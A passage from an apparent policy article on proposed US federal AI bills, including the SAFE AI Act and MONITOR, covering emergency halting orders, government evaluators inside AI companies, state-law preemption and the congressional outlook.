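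A law like these would replace much of the improvisation of June 2026. Officials worried about a model could follow a known procedure, and developers would know in advance what the government expected. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The bills would also give officials new ways to pressure developers. The Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the Fable order, would gain explicit power to stop releases. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the secretary might be able to stop a model before the government had published the standards for judging it. Evaluators stationed inside companies would probably notice dangers earlier, but they would also give the government more opportunities to make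 private requests. Whether the bills reduced abuse would depend largely on details such as deadlines for giving written reasons and a developer's right to appeal.

None of the three bills is mainly about procurement. A developer with an approved model could still lose its Pentagon contract over its usage policy, and a secretary could still try to turn other customers against it. But the bills would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a report by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. That override could have weakened the protection California's law gives a developer pressured to abandon its own framework.

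Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Hearings could uncover private demands that no court has seen. Passing a bill will be harder, because Trump can veto any law that limits his officials, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.
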